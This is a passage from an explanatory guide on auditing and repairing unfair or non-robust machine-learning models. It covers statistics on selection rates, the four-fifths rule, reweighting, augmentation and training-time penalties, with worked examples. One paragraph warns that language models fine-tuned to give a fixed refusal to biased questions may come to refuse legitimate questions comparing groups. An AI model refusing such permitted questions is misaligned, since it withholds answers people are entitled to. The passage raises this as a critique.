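Here p is a group's selection rate and n is its size. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, so it runs from about 1 to 9 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation, but the true gap could be anywhere from small to large.

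Suppose the second group has only 100 people, of whom the model selects 25. The rates and the ratio are the same, but the standard error rises to 4.6 points and the interval runs from about −4 to 14. That range includes no gap, a small gap in the other direction and a gap nearly three times the measured size. Adding people to the first group would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even with a million people in the first group, the interval would run from about −3.5 to 13.5.

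Measuring a change in the gap between two rounds takes more data than measuring the gap in one. Suppose a repair halves the gap by raising the second group's rate to 27.5%, and the team re-tests on 1,000 new people per group. The standard error of the change is about 2.8 points, which is larger than the change. The team would need around 10,000 people per group in each round for an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. Testing both models on the same people usually takes fewer, because much of the random variation from sampling affects both models similarly. But if the team keeps reusing one sample, it may tune the model to peculiarities of that sample.

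### The four-fifths rule

US employers and vendors of hiring software often compare the ratio of selection rates with a threshold of 0.80. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity that calls for justification. The example above passes at 0.83, although its gap is statistically significant. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.72 to 0.96, so the true ratio could be above or below 0.80.

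Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, trace the four-fifths rule to uncertainty about hiring tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Federal agencies had issued differing guidelines, and in 1978 the main ones agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Proving that a test was valid for the job was complex and costly, and employers whose tests had no adverse impact did not have to do it, so employers had a strong incentive to stay above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies intended the rule as a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserved attention. Under the Guidelines, smaller differences may count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they rest on small numbers.

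In court, a claimant first has to show a disparity, usually with statistics. Judges tend to rely on significance tests for this, sometimes alongside the ratio, and a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient to show the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, but the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded in June that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the Act's employment provisions. OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. According to the law firm Ogletree, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, projected that it would rescind the Guidelines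 in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule. Auditors can calculate the ratio with or without the Guidelines, so its statistical weaknesses remain relevant.

Raghavan and Kim's simplest objection to the four-fifths rule is that it ignores sample size. Suppose one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, below the rule's threshold of 0.8, so both fail. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed in the opposite direction. Even the larger firm's gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. But with enough data, significance tests detect differences too small to matter, so Raghavan and Kim want both the size of a gap and its significance taken into account.

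Selective employers can also fail the ratio test over smaller gaps in hiring rates. An employer that hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails with a gap of half a percentage point, while one that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes with a gap of 17 percentage points.

For the same reason, a developer can change the verdict by moving the cut-off score. Suppose the scores of two groups follow the same bell curve, except that group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. Three cut-offs applied to the same scores give these results:

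| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84.1% | 75.8% | 0.90 | 8.3 points |
| Middle | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.76 | 11.8 points |
| Strict | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 | 6.2 points |

The model passes with the lenient cut-off. But if a recruiter then works down the ranking and stops after filling the interview slots, the effective cut-off is much stricter and group B's disadvantage returns. A team should measure at the cut-off the organisation really uses, or measure the ranking itself if there is no cut-off.

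The result also depends on the test population. A model that passes on applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. Raghavan and Kim point out that a firm can also improve its result by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data, or avoid a statistically significant result by testing on few people. Sometimes the denominator is also open to choice. If a tool searches a platform for the ten best profiles, the relevant pool could be every user, everyone in the industry or only qualified people.

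Finally, selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. A model that selects people at random has nearly equal rates across groups but is useless. Raghavan and Kim would keep selection rates but also require measurements before launch of the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy in each group, and its calibration by group, meaning whether people with the same score have similar outcomes regardless of group. A developer can calculate these on held-out data with known outcomes, though the people in that data may not represent the real applicants. After launch, the employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so checks on the real applicants can measure little beyond selection rates.

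### Errors that more data does not cure

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around a team's estimate, but if the team is measuring the wrong thing, the narrower interval only makes it more confident in a misleading number.

The label a model predicts can be a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a 2019 study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used predicted health costs as a proxy for medical need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

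Comparing predicted with actual costs could have shown the algorithm to be equally accurate for both groups, and adding more patients would have made that result more certain. The researchers found the problem by comparing the health of people who had the same score. Other teams can make the same kind of comparison if they have a second measure of what the label is supposed to represent.

Labels can also be biased even if they describe the right thing. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 job applicants, of whom 500 would do the job well. Managers would rate all 500 in group A as good workers, but only 350 of the 500 in group B. A model that reproduces these ratings perfectly has no measured errors in either group, yet it misses 30% of the good workers in group B. Selection rates show the disparity, at 50% and 35%, because they are calculated without the labels. Raghavan and Kim count this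 as an advantage of tests based on selection rates. But as with Amsterdam's labels, a real difference between the groups could produce the same rates, so the gap is only a reason to investigate.

Analysts can train a separate model on each group and compare the two. If the models differ sharply, similar people may have received different labels. Analysts mostly use this check with simple linear models. Raghavan and Kim caution that technical methods alone cannot fully capture the problem.

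Organisations that do not record race sometimes infer it from surnames and neighbourhoods, and wrong guesses mix the groups. Suppose the true selection rates for two groups are 30% and 25%, and that 20% of the people in each inferred group really belong to the other. The measured rates are then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 25 = 29% and 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 30 = 26%. The measured gap is 3 points instead of 5, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

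That calculation assumes the wrong guesses are unrelated to the outcome. If the method tends to classify Black people in mostly White neighbourhoods as White, and lenders approve these people more often than other Black applicants, the inferred Black group loses applicants who are more likely to be approved, and the measured gap may be too large. A team can check the direction of the error on a sample of people who have stated their race. Asking everyone their race avoids guessing, but those who answer may differ from those who don't.

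### Averages that hide opposite disparities

Suppose a vendor's models recommend 60% of group A and 40% of group B for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If both groups apply equally to both jobs, each group's pooled rate is 50% and the ratio between the two rates is 1, even though the ratio within each job is 0.67. In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana, an assistant professor at Chapman University, used warehouse and finance jobs to explain a large study of hiring software.

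*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. One vendor, pymetrics, built the games and, for each client, trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

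The vendor aimed to remove bias from every model, and its researchers had reported pooled results that met the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues confirmed those results, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80, the gap was at least 1.96 standard errors and at least 30 applicants had stated their race. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions identified.

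| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |

Of all applications from Black people, 25.9% went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian people was 14.7%. If those positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of this adverse impact, since the ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.80 only in architecture and engineering.

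Bana told Dunham that opposite disparities cancelling out was "roughly the pattern we found", but the published counts fit dilution better. Too few positions had adverse impact on White applicants for large disparities against them to have offset much. More probably, small gaps at many positions diluted the large gaps at a minority of them. An average can hide either pattern. Testing each position would reveal both, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend it to regulators. New York City's official example for Local Law 144, its law on hiring algorithms, appears to pool data across positions and even employers.

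Testing each position separately brings back the problem of small groups. With 30 applicants in each of two groups and about half of them selected, the gap in selection rates must reach about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. Auditors therefore need the pooled figure for precision and the separate figures to show where gaps occur. The study also had no race data for about 60% of applicants and did not try to infer it, and its team expects that it undercounted the positions with adverse impact. Many applicants lived outside the United States, so the results apply an American standard to a global pool. The study did not establish whether any employer broke the law, and it could not test whether the recommendations were accurate.

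Even testing every position separately does not show how often the same person is rejected across several. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been around 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to reliance on a single vendor, which reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the study could not check this. The team compared its results with an earlier experiment in which rejections by 108 large firms looked independent. However, that experiment used fictitious résumés designed to be equally appealing, so it included no weak candidates for every firm to reject.

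### Measures of robustness

Fairness metrics compare groups under the same conditions. Robustness metrics compare conditions, and three are in common use.

Accuracy under a stated set of perturbations is the share of altered inputs that the model gets right. Teams need to report it with the kinds of alteration, their strength and how the results are combined. Suppose a model is right on 90%, 88%, 86% and 60% of the same photographs after four kinds of damage. The average is 81%. A stricter measure counts a photograph as correct only if the model gets all four damaged copies right. The result could be as high as 60% if the errors fall on the same photographs, or as low as 24% if they fall on different ones. Neither measure covers unlisted kinds of damage or shows which groups bear most of the errors. The *Two-Face* audit did show this, by comparing groups.

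Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups on a list. It shows when a model does poorly on a small group, which overall accuracy can hide. A model that is right for 95% of 900 people in one group and 60% of 100 people in another has an overall accuracy of 91.5% but a worst-group accuracy of 60%. The metric doesn't measure how well the model does on the other groups or on any group missing from the list. It also counts all errors equally, so it would not change if a repair replaced missed cases with the same number of wrong flags. The measured value tends to be too low when few people are tested in each group. If a model is right for exactly 90% of people in each of ten groups and the team tests 50 people per group, the lowest of the ten results will average about 83%.

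Loss of accuracy on a shifted population is the accuracy on the original test population minus the accuracy on a different one, such as applicants in another city or a later year. A model can have a small loss and still perform poorly. A model that falls from 70% to 69% loses less than one that falls from 95% to 85%, but is less accurate on both populations. The team also needs reliable labels for the new population, which are often scarce, and the result is of little use for predicting the loss under any other shift.

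The loss also doesn't show why accuracy fell. Suppose a model is right on 95% of simple applications and 75% of complicated ones. Its accuracy is 93% in a city where 90% of applications are simple, and 85% in a city where only half are. The loss is 8 points, although the model's accuracy on each kind of application is the same in both cities. Measuring accuracy separately for each kind would distinguish this change in the mix from a real decline on either kind.

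## Repairing the data: reweighting, augmentation and new examples

Once a team has measured a failure, it can repair the training data by changing the examples, or how much each one counts, and then retrain the same kind of model. The team needs people's protected characteristics for training and testing but not for each new decision, so a welfare office could use the retrained model without entering an applicant's nationality.

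### Reweighting

Reweighting, which Amsterdam applied to Smart Check, gives some training examples more influence than others. The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders devised the usual formula:

weight(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of examples that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually has it, so combinations rarer than expected get weights above 1.

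Suppose 30 of the 60 people in group A and 10 of the 40 people in group B have a positive label. Overall, 40% of the labels are positive.

| Examples | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 30 | 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 24 |
| A, negative | 30 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.2 | 36 |
| B, positive | 10 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 | 16 |
| B, negative | 30 | 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 24 |

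Weighting changes the positive rates from 50% and 25% to 40% in both groups (24/60 and 16/40). During training, the error on each example is multiplied by its weight, so an error on a positive example from group B counts twice as much as an equal error on a negative example from the same group. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on repair methods, notes that the training software has to accept weights.

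The formula makes group and label unrelated in the weighted training data, but the trained model may still select the two groups at different rates or have different error rates for them. *FairReweighing* (2025), which extends the method to numerical outcomes, proves that error rates will be equal on the training data if people with the same label have the same mix of features in both groups, a condition that real data seldom meet.

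Even then, selection rates can differ between groups. Suppose the repaired model selects 80% of actual positives and 20% of actual negatives in each group. It selects 44% of both groups in the weighted data. The people it assesses after launch are not weighted, so if their base rates are still 50% and 25%, it selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B.

### Who pays for the repair

Logistic regression is a simple model that adds up a contribution from each feature and converts the total into a probability. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) derives how reweighting shifts the scores of a well-fitted logistic regression that includes group membership as a feature. Reweighting multiplies each person's odds by the overall odds of a positive label divided by the odds in that person's group. In the example, this factor is 2/3 in group A and 2 in group B. With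 a cut-off of 50%, the decision changes both for somebody in group A, whose score drops from 55% to 45%, and for somebody in group B, whose score rises from 40% to 57%.

Reweighting moves a small group's scores further than a large group's, because the large group dominates the overall rate. To measure the effect, Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people each, with accurate labels. In one setting, the minority was 20% of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. Reweighting a logistic regression reduced the gap between the two groups' positive prediction rates from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

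The repair stopped halfway because the weights reflect only the groups' overall rates. Among people who were otherwise alike, belonging to the minority doubled the odds of a positive label. The groups' overall odds differed by a factor of 1.4, and the weights cancelled only that factor.

After reweighting, the model missed 36.8% of true cases in the minority, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three quarters of that reduction came from worse results for the minority. With a decision tree, which had almost no gap before, reweighting created one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for all six types of model, so a team that checked only accuracy would not have noticed these changes. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs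 in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,212 posts about 13 fairness libraries and found that users often did not know how to validate their results after a repair.

Whether the extra missed cases are a harm depends on the labels and on what a positive prediction leads to. A missed case of depression leaves a patient without care, while a missed error in a welfare application spares somebody an investigation. If doctors screen a minority less often, its recorded rate of a condition may be too low, and raising its scores may correct a mistake. Reweighting therefore suits an organisation that wants equal selection rates and has evidence that biased judgement favoured one group over the other. It is a poor choice for reducing missed cases in one group without adding them in another.

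A team can also search for weights. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, compared weights from the formula, equal weights, and weights found by a program that repeatedly combined and altered its best candidates. Across 11 datasets, the search often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but its advantage varied with the fairness metric and was clearest for selection rates. Saini and colleagues compared the final candidates on test data, which may favour a method that produces many of them.

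### Weights from the wrong sample

The formula uses proportions from the training sample, so the weights are unstable when the sample is small. To illustrate the calculation, Saini and colleagues use ten firefighters who sat a promotion exam, seven of them White and three Hispanic. Only one Hispanic candidate was promoted, and that example gets a weight of 1.8. If a second Hispanic candidate had been promoted, the weight would have been 1.05.

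A large sample can still be unrepresentative. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) proves that reweighting can correct for severe under-representation of a group's positive or negative examples if the examples in the sample have the same mix of features as the missing ones. This condition holds when records are lost at random, but usually not when cases are investigated selectively. Suppose a welfare office investigates migrants only when several people are registered at one address. The data will contain few migrants whose applications had other kinds of error, and reweighting cannot supply the missing examples.

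The sample can also hide a disparity. If 40% of the investigated files in each group are positive, every weight is 1, so reweighting changes nothing, even if the positive rates among all applicants are 10% in one group and 5% in the other.

### Resampling

Resampling changes the number of examples instead of their weights. In the example above, a team could drop 6 of group A's positives and duplicate 6 of its negatives, then duplicate 6 of group B's positives and drop 6 of its negatives. This gives the same totals as reweighting. The team can choose those examples at random or, in the preferential version that *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) describes, from those near the model's decision boundary. Subsetting is cruder. It cuts every combination of group and label to the size of the smallest, which here would leave 40 of the 100 examples.

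With large neural networks, discarding data can work better than weighting it. *Importance Tempering* (2022) cites studies in which weights had little or no effect on results for new data once a network fitted all its training examples. When the error on an example is almost zero, multiplying it by a weight such as 1.6 hardly matters. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment on very large models in which discarding some of the majority group's examples reduced errors on the minority group, but giving the minority group more weight did not.

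*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports how worst-group accuracy changed as networks trained. One network learned to recognise blond hair from 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Its worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training when the team balanced the groups by weighting or by drawing rare examples more often, but not when they used subsetting, which discards examples from the larger groups. A plausible reason is that the network saw the few pictures of blond men so often that it fitted their quirks. Subsetting avoids this repetition, but making all four combinations of sex and hair colour equally common would leave only 5,548 pictures.

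Balancing also removes only the link that the team balances. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones after adding a strip of coloured noise to each image. In the training data, the colour nearly gave away the answer. The table shows accuracy on new images in which neither the colour nor any other added mark was related to the digit:

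| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the digit | 72% | 38% |
| Same link, removed by balancing | 88% | 84% |
| Colour balanced, but a second mark also linked to the digit | 65% | 56% |

The second mark was a green cross whose position was correlated with the size of the digit. The same problem arises if a team balances hiring data by sex but not by part-time work, which is still correlated with both sex and the label. Balancing is most reliable when the characteristic is linked to the label only by an accident of how the data arose, and when the features that matter look the same in every group. Schrouff and colleagues also found that balancing can interfere with a fairness penalty during training, so a team that uses both needs to test them together.

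### Copies with the protected trait changed

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each example with the protected trait changed and the label kept. In the running example, group A gains copies of B's 40 people, and B gains copies of A's 60. Each group then has 40 positives among 100 examples, the same 40% that reweighting produces. Each example also has a counterpart in the other group whose other features are identical, so the trait itself carries no information about the label.

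This repair should work when the model uses the trait directly, for example through a name or pronoun, but it does little about proxies. Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so the copies would have been exact duplicates, and adding them would have left the model essentially unchanged. Reweighting, by contrast, can weaken the influence of features that correlate with nationality.

The copies can also be wrong. Changing only the recorded sex of a pregnant patient creates an impossible record, and some labels, such as a diagnosis of breast cancer, depend on sex. If managers underrated women, copying the women's ratings to invented men equalises the averages but leaves the individual ratings wrong.

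### Generic augmentation and the 2026 benchmark

Generic augmentation ignores protected traits. It adds altered versions of all the examples, such as rotated pictures or pictures with different colours, so that the model relies less on incidental details. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared one such method, RandAugment, with 12 other repairs on seven image collections. They tuned every method separately on each collection, which took more than 10,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. The table gives accuracy, or AUC for the two medical collections, with the gap between groups in points:

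| Collection and groups | Score, ordinary | Score, RandAugment | Gap, ordinary | Gap, RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, men and women | 86.57 | 86.72 | 6.76 | 6.80 |
| UTKFace, White and non-White | 92.75 | 93.19 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| FairFace, men and women | 66.76 | 68.37 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| Facet, men and women | 67.55 | 67.83 | 4.31 | 3.78 |
| HAM10000, younger and older patients | 88.35 | 89.09 | 4.11 | 4.99 |
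| Fitz17k, lighter and darker skin | 89.74 | 91.29 | 2.92 | 2.51 |
| Waterbirds, land and water backgrounds | 85.63 | 86.09 | 2.87 | 3.14 |

The overall score rose on all seven collections, and the worse-off group's score rose on six and stayed the same on the other. Tan and colleagues call this fairness without harm. But the gap between the groups' scores narrowed on only two collections, because the better-off group usually gained more. Differences in selection rates narrowed on five. Most of the changes were small, so generic augmentation is unlikely to remove a large disparity.

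Tan and colleagues found that a well-tuned model trained without a fairness method often matched the specialised repairs, and that no method was best on every dataset. However, they still chose among the candidate models by how close each came to the best result seen for both groups. Some of the improvement that other studies credit to a repair may therefore come from better training settings. A team can check this by tuning the unrepaired model just as carefully and comparing the two.

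Resampling narrowed the gap in scores on only one dataset, HAM10000. On Waterbirds, where most training pictures show water birds over water and land birds over land, it greatly reduced differences in error rates between backgrounds, but the gap in accuracy grew. Tan and colleagues warn that artificial links, like this one between bird and background, may be easier to remove than disparities between groups of people, so success on Waterbirds is weak evidence about fairness.

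The benchmark also covered vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. These models received no further training for the benchmark. Larger models were not reliably fairer. For Google's Gemma 3, the average gap was 10.5 points in the smallest version, 2.1 in the middle one and 3.2 in the largest. LLaVA's average gap grew from 3.9 points in the smallest version to 7.3 in the largest.

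### Adding failures that testers find

The main experiments on training models on failures found by adversarial testers are from 2019 to 2021 and used language models much weaker than today's. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), people wrote messages to fool a detector of offensive language, in three rounds of 1,000 examples. After each round, the developers retrained the detector on an existing set of comments and the examples from all rounds so far.

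Training on such failures does not necessarily make a model more robust in general. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either normally or adversarially, with a bonus for each adversarial question that a model got wrong. It then trained separate models on equal numbers of normal and adversarial questions. One model scored 6 to 9 points higher on three adversarial tests when trained on adversarial questions that a model had got wrong than when trained on normal questions. But on 12 other collections of questions, adversarial training usually gave worse results.

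More rounds can change the outcome. Later in 2021, in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in which workers wrote sentences that did or did not follow from one of ten paragraphs. One group worked without a model, a second tried to write sentences that the same model would misclassify in every round, and a third did this with a model that the team retrained after each round. Experts separately wrote nearly 1,000 test sentences without trying to make any model fail.

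For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model. By the end, the model trained on adversarial sentences, which were written to fool a continually updated model, made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, although it was trained on slightly fewer verified examples. The adversarial sentences were more varied and contained fewer accidental clues to the answer.

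The two results are compatible because Kaushik and colleagues used thousands of passages and tested on different material, whereas Wallace and colleagues trained and tested on the same ten paragraphs. Many rounds can therefore cover a narrow task thoroughly, but the Wallace experiment does not show that the gains carry over to new subjects. Neither study measured disparities between protected groups. Choosing examples needs particular care when the goal is fairness. If testers collect mainly abusive messages that mention Muslims, the next model may flag any mention of Muslims unless the team also adds harmless messages that mention them.

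### Fine-tuning on metamorphic test cases

A program can produce new examples more cheaply than people can. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) starts with questions that invite a prejudiced answer, such as whether men or women are lazier. It then rewords each one in six ways that keep its meaning, for example by swapping the order of the groups or presenting the question as hypothetical.

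The team applied the transformations to 385 questions, which gave 2,695 training examples including the originals. It paired each with a fixed reply, such as "I can't answer that", and added an equal number of ordinary factual questions. It then fine-tuned three language models, meaning that it trained existing models further on these examples. The share of unbiased answers on the test questions rose as follows:

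| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.7% | 88.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B-Instruct | 76.0% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 54.9% | 87.6% |

Showing the models seven examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, was less dependable. It lowered the share of unbiased answers for both LLaMA models and raised it for the DeepSeek model.

The test cases were only partly independent of the training cases. Salimian and colleagues sampled another 385 questions for testing, but they drew them from the same collection and used the same three sentence templates and six transformations. The gains therefore show that the models handled new questions of a familiar kind. To check whether the repair extends to unfamiliar wording, a team could leave one template and one transformation out of training and test on those.

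The models might also have learned to refuse any question that compares groups. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, but those questions were about topics unrelated to protected groups, such as the pH of pure water. The study did not test whether a fine-tuned model would still answer a legitimate question, such as whether women earn less than men on average.

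## Repairing the training objective and the decision thresholds

A team can also leave the training examples alone and change what the training procedure tries to achieve. Training normally adjusts a model to minimise its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the correct answers. Many repairs add a second term:

minimise: loss + λ × penalty

The penalty is large when the model has the fault that the team wants to remove, such as a disparity between groups. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much extra loss is acceptable in return for a smaller penalty. Suppose three models are possible, the loss is the error rate and the penalty is the gap in selection rates, both in percentage points:

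| Model | Error | Gap | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 12.0 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 12.8 | 16 | 20 |
| C | 16 | 2 | 16.2 | 17 | 18 |

Model A has the lowest total when λ is 0.1, model B when λ is 0.5, and model C when λ is 1. At 0.5, the developer accepts up to half a point of extra error for each point of reduction in the gap. The right λ depends on the scales of the two terms, so a value that works in one project may be far too high or low in another. Teams usually try several values and compare the results on held-out data.

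Sometimes a model can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports results on COMPAS, a set of records of US criminal defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. With λ at 0.3, a gap in error rates fell from 0.242 to 0.130, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy is harder to control on small datasets. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found erratic results as λ varied on a credit dataset of 1,000 records.

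The methods differ in when they need people's protected traits:

| Repair | What it does | Trait needed to build it | Trait needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity penalty | Minimises loss plus λ × disparity | Yes | No |
| Adversary | Minimises loss while making the trait hard to guess | Yes | No |
| Fairness constraints | Minimises loss with the disparity below a limit | Yes | No |
| Worst-group training | Minimises the highest loss of any group | Yes | No |
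| Adversarial training for robustness | Minimises loss on the worst permitted alteration | No | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | Changes the cut-offs of a finished model | Yes | Yes |

### A penalty on the disparity

Developers often penalise the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities, which changes smoothly as the model is adjusted. Most training procedures cannot use the gap in selection rates itself, because they improve a model through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually changes nobody's decision. The selection-rate gap then stays the same, so it doesn't show which adjustments would reduce it.

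That substitute can be misleading. Suppose everyone in group A has a predicted probability of 55%, while half of group B have 95% and half have 15%. Both averages are 55%, so the penalty is zero. But with a cut-off of 50%, the model selects all of group A and only half of group B. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a penalty on a smoothed version of the thresholded decision instead. On three datasets, its method had a lower loss than a penalty on raw probabilities at the same level of disparity.

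### An adversary that tries to guess the trait

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a second model, the adversary, to guess a person's protected trait from the first model's output. If the best possible adversary can do no better than chance, the output carries no information about the trait. Each training step has three parts:

1. The main model makes its predictions, and the adversary guesses the trait from them.
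2. The adversary adjusts itself to guess better.
3. The main model adjusts itself to predict better, but drops any part of the adjustment that would help the adversary and adds a push that makes the adversary's guesses worse. A number like λ sets the strength of the push.

The adversary's inputs determine which kind of fairness the training encourages. An adversary that receives only the prediction pushes the model towards equal selection rates across groups. If it also receives the correct answer, the prediction helps it identify a person's group only when predictions differ between groups among people with the same correct answer. This pushes the model towards equalised odds, meaning equal true positive and false positive rates across groups.

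The main model does not need the trait as an input, but may use it if it is available. In an invented example, an ordinary model gave positive weight both to the trait and to a feature that correlated with it. After training against an adversary that received only the prediction, the weight on the trait became negative, which cancelled the effect of the correlated feature. A model repaired this way needs each new person's trait as an input.

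Models are difficult to train with adversarial debiasing. Zhang and colleagues had to increase the adversary's weight gradually, because otherwise the model often ended up closer to equal selection rates than to the equalised odds they wanted. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) explains that too little weight leaves the bias in place, while too much may make the predictions useless, since random predictions would also satisfy the adversary test.

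### Explicit fairness constraints

The developer can set the largest acceptable disparity as a constraint and let the training procedure find λ, rather than choose λ for a penalty and measure the resulting disparity afterwards. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) treats constrained training as a game between a learner, which trains models, and an auditor, which sets the penalty for violating each constraint.

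Suppose an employer allows a gap of up to 2 percentage points in selection rates, and the first model selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B. The auditor puts more weight on the shortfall in group B. The learner then trains a new model on the same people, with a higher penalty for rejecting members of group B and a lower penalty for rejecting members of group A. The auditor measures the gap again and adjusts the weight, and they repeat these steps until neither can do much better by changing its own choice. The learner can use any training method that accepts a different penalty for each example. Unlike ordinary reweighting, which sets its weights once from the labels, this procedure revises them each time the auditor measures the model's behaviour.

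This produces a collection of models, and the system picks one at random for each decision. If one model favours group A by 6 points and another favours group B by 2, using each half the time gives a gap of 2 points in group A's favour. But two identical applicants can receive different decisions.

The limit applies to the training data, so the gap among new applicants may be larger, particularly if a group is small. Agarwal and colleagues also note that their guarantees become meaningless if a developer demands several definitions of fairness that contradict one another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested this procedure alongside reweighting, adjusted predictions and a penalty, and found that methods which reduced one of its two fairness metrics tended to increase the other.

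### Training on the worst-performing group

Worst-group training minimizes the highest average loss among a list of groups, rather than the average loss over all examples. During training, it calculates each group's loss and gives more weight to groups with higher losses. Making the model worse for better-off groups does not alone improve the objective, because only the worst group's loss counts.

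Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on the celebrity photographs with few blond men. On its own, it achieved nothing:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group, standard settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong regularisation | 95.8% | 37.8% |
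| Worst-group, strong regularisation | 93.5% | 86.7% |

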